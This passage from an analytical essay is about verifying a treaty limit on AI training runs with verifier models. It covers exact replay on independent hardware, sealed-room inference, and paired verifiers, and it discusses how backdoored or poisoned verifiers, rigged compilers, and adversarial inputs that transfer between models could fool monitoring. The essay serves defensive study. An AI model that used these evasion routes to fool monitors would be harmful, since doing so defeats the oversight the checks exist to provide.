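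Such a processor manages a few thousand multiplications a second, too few to train a useful network, but it could easily compare two hashes. Cankaya proposes a similar division of labour, in which each state has its own simple machine that it trusts and uses fast commercial chips for the heavy computation. The simple machine gives a fast chip the inputs but not the answer that the other side has claimed, so a rigged chip cannot just copy that answer. The chip could still produce the same wrong answer as A's machines if A had rigged both, so B needs chips that A played no part in making.

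Baker describes how nuclear inspectors also protect their instruments with tamper-evident seals and test them on samples of known composition. Seals would help here too, but testing a chip on known calculations has the same weakness as testing a model on known records, because a trojan that activates only on a secret pattern will pass the test.

The better safeguard is to repeat the run on unrelated hardware, which is the strongest reason to want exact replay across chips from different makers. AMD and Nvidia are both American companies, so matching results from their chips would do little to reassure a rival of the United States. The rival would want to replay the run on a chip designed and made at home. The OPEN-1B software also runs on ordinary processors, and more countries can make those than can make leading AI chips.

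### Compilers

A compiler translates the code that both states have read into machine instructions for the chip. Baker and colleagues mention a trick that the computer scientist Ken Thompson described in 1984. A rigged compiler can insert a backdoor into the programs it translates, including new versions of the compiler, so the backdoor survives even when nobody can find a trace of it in any source code.

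Exact replay also helps rule out a rigged compiler. Each state can write or choose its own compiler and basic mathematical routines. The machine instructions will differ, but the agreed arithmetic leaves only one correct set of weights. If the two sets of tools share no code and produce the same hash, a rigged compiler on one side cannot explain the match. The states lose this advantage if they accept weights that match only approximately, because a tolerance wide enough for rounding differences may also hide a deliberate change.

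### Checking the weights in use

After a successful joint run, both states hold the same file of weights and know its hash. A can still cheat when the verifier runs. The records from A's sites are secret, so the verifier probably has to run inside A's facilities, where a dishonest operator could show inspectors the right file and run a different one. A could also cheat by changing the software that prepares the records, so the agreed hash should also cover that software and the rule that turns the model's output into a verdict.

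Cankaya proposes putting several computers in a sealed room at the site, one trusted by each state and one by a third party. Glass splitters send every record to all of the computers. The splitters contain no electronics, and both sides can check them under a microscope. Each computer runs the agreed model, and a verdict leaves the room only if all of them produce the same one. B then relies on a machine it built and loaded itself. A can see everything that leaves the room, which protects its secrets. B's machine could still leak one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose, so the states would agree on a limit for such disagreements.

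This again needs chips that produce exactly the same results, but that is easier to achieve when running a model than when training one. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) reports a method that gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia chip for the layers that do most of the arithmetic in a language model. An earlier method usually produced the same words but not the same underlying numbers. If the verifier gives only two verdicts, it may be enough for the chips to produce the same verdict, with a rule for the rare record that falls on the boundary between the two.

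If A insists on running the model on its own machines, B can ask for past verdicts to be recomputed in the sealed room. By Cankaya's figures, if 300 random checks find no mismatch, B can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the results are false. But if A needs to falsify only a few days' verdicts in several years, the false verdicts are too rare for sampling to catch reliably. Recomputing every verdict is practical if the model is small.

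B can also test what is in the machine's memory by asking for randomly chosen pieces of the weights and timing the answers. Reading from the machine's own memory takes about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching the data from another machine takes one or two microseconds. To leave no room for a second model, B can fill the rest of the memory with random numbers and ask for those too. Cankaya says that nobody has yet shown that such timing can distinguish one server's memory from another's in a real data centre. Even if it can, the test shows only that the right weights are present, and A's software might still override them.

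Finally, the chips could sign a certificate that ties each verdict to a particular model and record. Baker and colleagues describe this option but doubt that today's chips are secure enough for it. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the necessary features. A could certify anything if it extracted the signing key from a single chip.

### What each check leaves to trust

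| Method | What it secures | Cost | What B must still trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states run the whole job | The weights match the agreed package bit for bit | Two full runs, each slowed by exact arithmetic | Its own chips and compiler, and the agreed code and data |
| Replaying 50 segments in 1,000 | Widespread tampering; a single altered segment escapes 95% of the time | 5% of a run | A, for every segment not replayed |
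| Training transcript | Most of the declared training took place on the declared data | As little as 1.3% of a run, plus any retraining | A not to have made small additions or edits |
| Cryptographic proof of training | Every step was correct, even if the data stay secret | 22 minutes per step for a small network in 2024 | The proof system and its setup, and whoever supplied the hidden data |
| Several computers in a sealed room | Each verdict comes from the agreed model | A guarded room with three sets of machines at each site | Its own machine and the people guarding the room |
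| Recomputing past verdicts | The verdicts checked came from the agreed model | Depends on the share checked; low for a small model | A, for every verdict not checked |
| Timed memory tests | The agreed weights are present, with little room for others | Timing equipment near the machine, and tens of minutes of downtime to fill its memory | Its own timing device, and A's software to use the weights |
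| Certificates signed by chips | Each verdict comes from the agreed model, if no key has leaked | Possibly new chips | The chips' designer and manufacturer |

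## Running two separately trained verifiers and comparing them

Joint training requires the two states to agree on every record and every line of code, and then repeat the run in slow, exact arithmetic. They can avoid this if each trains its own verifier. Both verifiers read the same records from every site, and people investigate whenever the verdicts differ.

Suppose A starts a forbidden run and puts its trigger into the records. A's model classifies the run as within the limit, but nothing in B's model is built to react to the trigger. B's model doesn't contain A's public key, so it processes A's signature as a few hundred odd bits. A planted blind spot fails too, because the key in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* fits only the first layer that A drew to match it. On a first layer that B drew, the key works no better than any other list of plus and minus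 ones. B's model classifies the run as over the limit, and people go to the site because the two models disagree.

The lattice backdoor is an exception because such a large shift disrupts any model built on random Fourier features. If B's verifier were also built on them, A's key might fool it about half the time, so B should choose another type of network.

A therefore has to fool B's model without a key. At most, A can use a backdoor in its own model to make that model useless, which leaves B relying on B's model. A's model is still worth running because it catches some of B's honest mistakes and protects A against false accusations.

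B's verifier may not need to be as large as A's. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) finds poisoned training examples by comparing their responses with those of a reference model less than a tenth the size of the model under attack. The defence works as long as the same attacker has not compromised both models.

### Counting shared errors

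Suppose each verifier errs on a share p of N reports, and the second errs on a share c of the reports that the first gets wrong. Then

shared errors = N · p · c,

disagreements = 2 · N · p · (1 − c).

Suppose each model has an error rate of 2% on 10,000 reports, about a year of daily records from 27 sites. If the errors are independent, c is also 2%. The models would disagree on 392 reports, slightly more than one a day, and both would be wrong on only 4. Either model alone would be wrong on 200.

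If the second model errs in 60% of the cases where the first does, shared errors rise to 120 and disagreements fall to 160. The inspectors have less than half as much work, but they miss 30 times as many errors. A low number of disagreements therefore doesn't prove that the arrangement works well.

These figures assume nobody is tampering with the models. If A has a working backdoor, a violation goes undetected whenever B's model misses it, which happens 2% of the time at B's usual error rate and more often if A disguises the violation well.

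### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, and the system compares the outputs. Software engineers have long hoped that separate development would make the programs' errors independent. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs written by students at two universities. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile.

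The programs were very reliable, and six passed all one million random tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures would have produced about 126. Several students had made the same geometry mistakes, such as overlooking one of the two ways three points can lie on a line. The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so separating the teams had not prevented them.

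Supporters of the method objected. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing the work. Forty years later, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents and found 429 tests with shared failures, compared with 115 expected. Many programs had used the circle through three points when the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

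Redundancy still reduced failures. When Ron and colleagues took majority votes within every possible group of three programs, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. About two-thirds of the groups never failed, but the worst group failed 419 tests because voting cannot correct a mistake that most of the group shares.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that testing cannot justify the assumption that programs fail independently when reliability must be extremely high. To be 95% confident that their two verifiers err together on fewer than one report in 10,000, the states would need to test them on about 30,000 reports with known answers and find none that both get wrong. Even those reports would not include A's best disguise.

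### Measurements on AI models

The assumed figure of 60% is realistic for leading language models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. The models were wrong about 8% of the time, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. For two models with the same error rate p and correlation ρ,

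c = p + ρ(1 − p) = 0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92 ≈ 0.60.

Buying verifiers from different companies did not help much. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the correlation between errors averaged 0.42 between companies and 0.40 among three Gemini models from Google. Pairing a leading model with a much weaker open one reduced it to 0.07. At that correlation, two verifiers that are each wrong on 2% of reports would both be wrong on only about 18 reports in 10,000. But the weaker models were wrong about a third of the time, and a verifier that bad would produce more disagreements than the inspectors could handle.

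This 60% is different from the 60% in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025). That paper found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two verifiers with only two possible verdicts always agree when both are wrong, so the states need to know how often both are wrong instead.

Choosing models from different countries may not solve the problem either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models, including American and Chinese ones, whether one sentence follows from another. With k models and an average error correlation ρ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

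k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2.

All nine models were wrong on 5.1% of the questions. Many of these questions also divided human annotators, so the models might share fewer errors on clearer ones. In forecasting, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

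Using a different kind of model for the second verifier may not prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors between language models and "decision models", a separate kind of automated judge, but could not determine why.

Investigating disagreements makes better use of several models than voting does. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the models was right. A majority vote discards a correct answer that only one model gives, but under the treaty an inspector would investigate the disagreement.

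*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied programs written by 12 models and found that failures coincided even more on unusual inputs, such as those at the limits of what a problem allows. This is worrying because a disguised training run is also an unusual input, and A would design it to be difficult. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, while Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models had more similar errors, so the states would have to measure how often their own two verifiers fail together.

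None of this work used meter records. Two networks trained from scratch on separate records may well share fewer errors than language models trained on much of the same internet text.

### Inputs that fool both models

A can also search for records that fool both verifiers. Researchers call it transfer when an input crafted against one model fools another. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors of faked images and altered the fakes slightly to get them past one detector at a time. Both attack methods fooled the targeted detector more than 99% of the time, but the same images fooled other detectors only 7% of the time with one method and 20% with the other.

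Those averages understate the danger. Mamede and colleagues also found that, when they altered a fake using many other detectors, at least one version got past the target detector 64% of the time, even when they excluded source detectors that shared the target's base network or all of its training data. A real attacker would succeed less often without knowing which version would work. A could learn something about which versions work by varying its permitted runs and watching which ones cause disagreements. B could make that information outdated by retraining its verifier often.

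The risk depends heavily on the pair of models. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) tested models that read ballots and found a transfer rate as low as 0.6% for one pair, but never zero. A can also raise the risk by crafting its inputs on models trained to resist such attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that inputs crafted this way transfer significantly better to other models.

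B must also keep its weights secret. If A steals them, it can attack B's model directly and no longer needs transfer.

### Shared parts

Mamede and colleagues measured how much more often attacks transferred when two detectors had something in common. The table gives the increase in percentage points.

| What the detectors shared | AutoAttack | Carlini–Wagner attack |
|---|---|---|
| The same base network | 22 | 13 |
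| The same kind of pre-training | 9 | 21 |
| The same training data | 3 | 19 |
| The same broad family of network | 4 | 7 |

Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. On a leaderboard of 349 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8.

If both verifiers are built on the same base model and someone has planted a backdoor in it, both could inherit the backdoor, and a single key would then work on both. Poisoned text in shared pre-training data could have the same effect.

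B might also save work by using A's verifier to label its training records, but B's model would then learn many of that verifier's ordinary mistakes. B's model probably wouldn't learn a rare trigger, because ordinary records don't contain one, but language models have picked up hidden preferences from another model's harmless-looking answers. Each state should therefore label its own records and start from random weights, or at least from a different base model.

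### Settling disagreements

A disagreement between the two verifiers doesn't show which one is wrong. *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that has several servers repeat the same training steps and looks for results that differ from the rest. When half the servers planted backdoors, the method identified 99.6% of the dishonest ones. It assumes that dishonest servers don't collude or plant identical backdoors, which is easier to believe of rival states than of companies. But it needs at least three servers to identify the outlier, and the treaty has only two states.

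Each state also has reasons to bias its verifier. A can train its model to miss violations at A's sites, while B may want false alarms because they give its inspectors access to A's data centres. The states can test both models on records from a shared test site and reveal the correct labels only afterwards. A biased model might still pass if it identifies national sites by their chips or cooling systems and behaves differently there.

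If the models are secret, neither state can examine the other's for such a bias. They can at least prevent later changes by exchanging hashes of their weights before the records exist. They should also commit to their verdicts before revealing them, as in the coin flip, so that neither can wait for the other's answer before deciding whether to disagree. A may also fear that B's model will leak A's secrets, so the model should run in a sealed room that lets out only the verdict.

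Someone then has to find out what the chips were doing. Baker and colleagues describe evidence that does not depend on either verifier, including staff interviews, whistleblower reports and national intelligence. A could also declare what it ran, and part of that work could be repeated on a small computing cluster that both sides trust. A neutral state could weigh this evidence, but A would have to show it some secrets.

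The treaty also needs a rule for unresolved disputes. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that turned its signals red whenever its two programs disagreed, but a treaty has no equally safe default. If unresolved disputes have no consequences, A can avoid penalties by having its model keep disagreeing, and if they count as violations, B can create disputes to put A in violation. A reasonable compromise is to allow a closer inspection after an unresolved dispute but require several parties to approve any penalty, a safeguard that Baker and colleagues recommend for enforcement.

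### Choosing an arrangement

The states can choose between the three arrangements as follows.

1. Compare the cost of a missed violation with the cost of investigations. Let q be the chance that A has a backdoor and will use it to hide a forbidden run this year. If the models' errors are independent, adding B's verifier brings 392 investigations and will probably expose the run. It is worth the trouble if missing the run would cost more than 392/q investigations, or about 7,800 when q is 5%.
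2. If a miss would cost less than that, or B cannot train a verifier, use A's model under safeguards. Both states should control the format of the records, and B can add the self-correction of Goldwasser and Shafer for any part of the verdict that suits it.
3. If a miss would cost more, ask what has to stay secret. Joint training suits states that will show each other their training records or make new ones together, and that accept that both will hold the weights. If either condition is unacceptable, use paired models.
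4. Check the computing budget. Joint training with full replay takes two slow, exact runs, while paired models take two ordinary runs but need investigators for as long as the treaty lasts. For a large language model, the cost of exact replay may decide the matter in favour of a pair with different base models.
5. If even one missed violation would be disastrous, combine the two. The jointly trained model gives the official verdict, and each state also runs a private verifier. If the private verifier disagrees, the state can demand an inspection.

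To verify a limit on large training runs, A and B should probably use both a joint model and private verifiers. A single hidden run could give the state that cheats a lasting lead, and a network that reads only meter records takes little enough compute to train several times. The states can train the joint model on records from a shared test site, and each can add its own secret records when training its private verifier.
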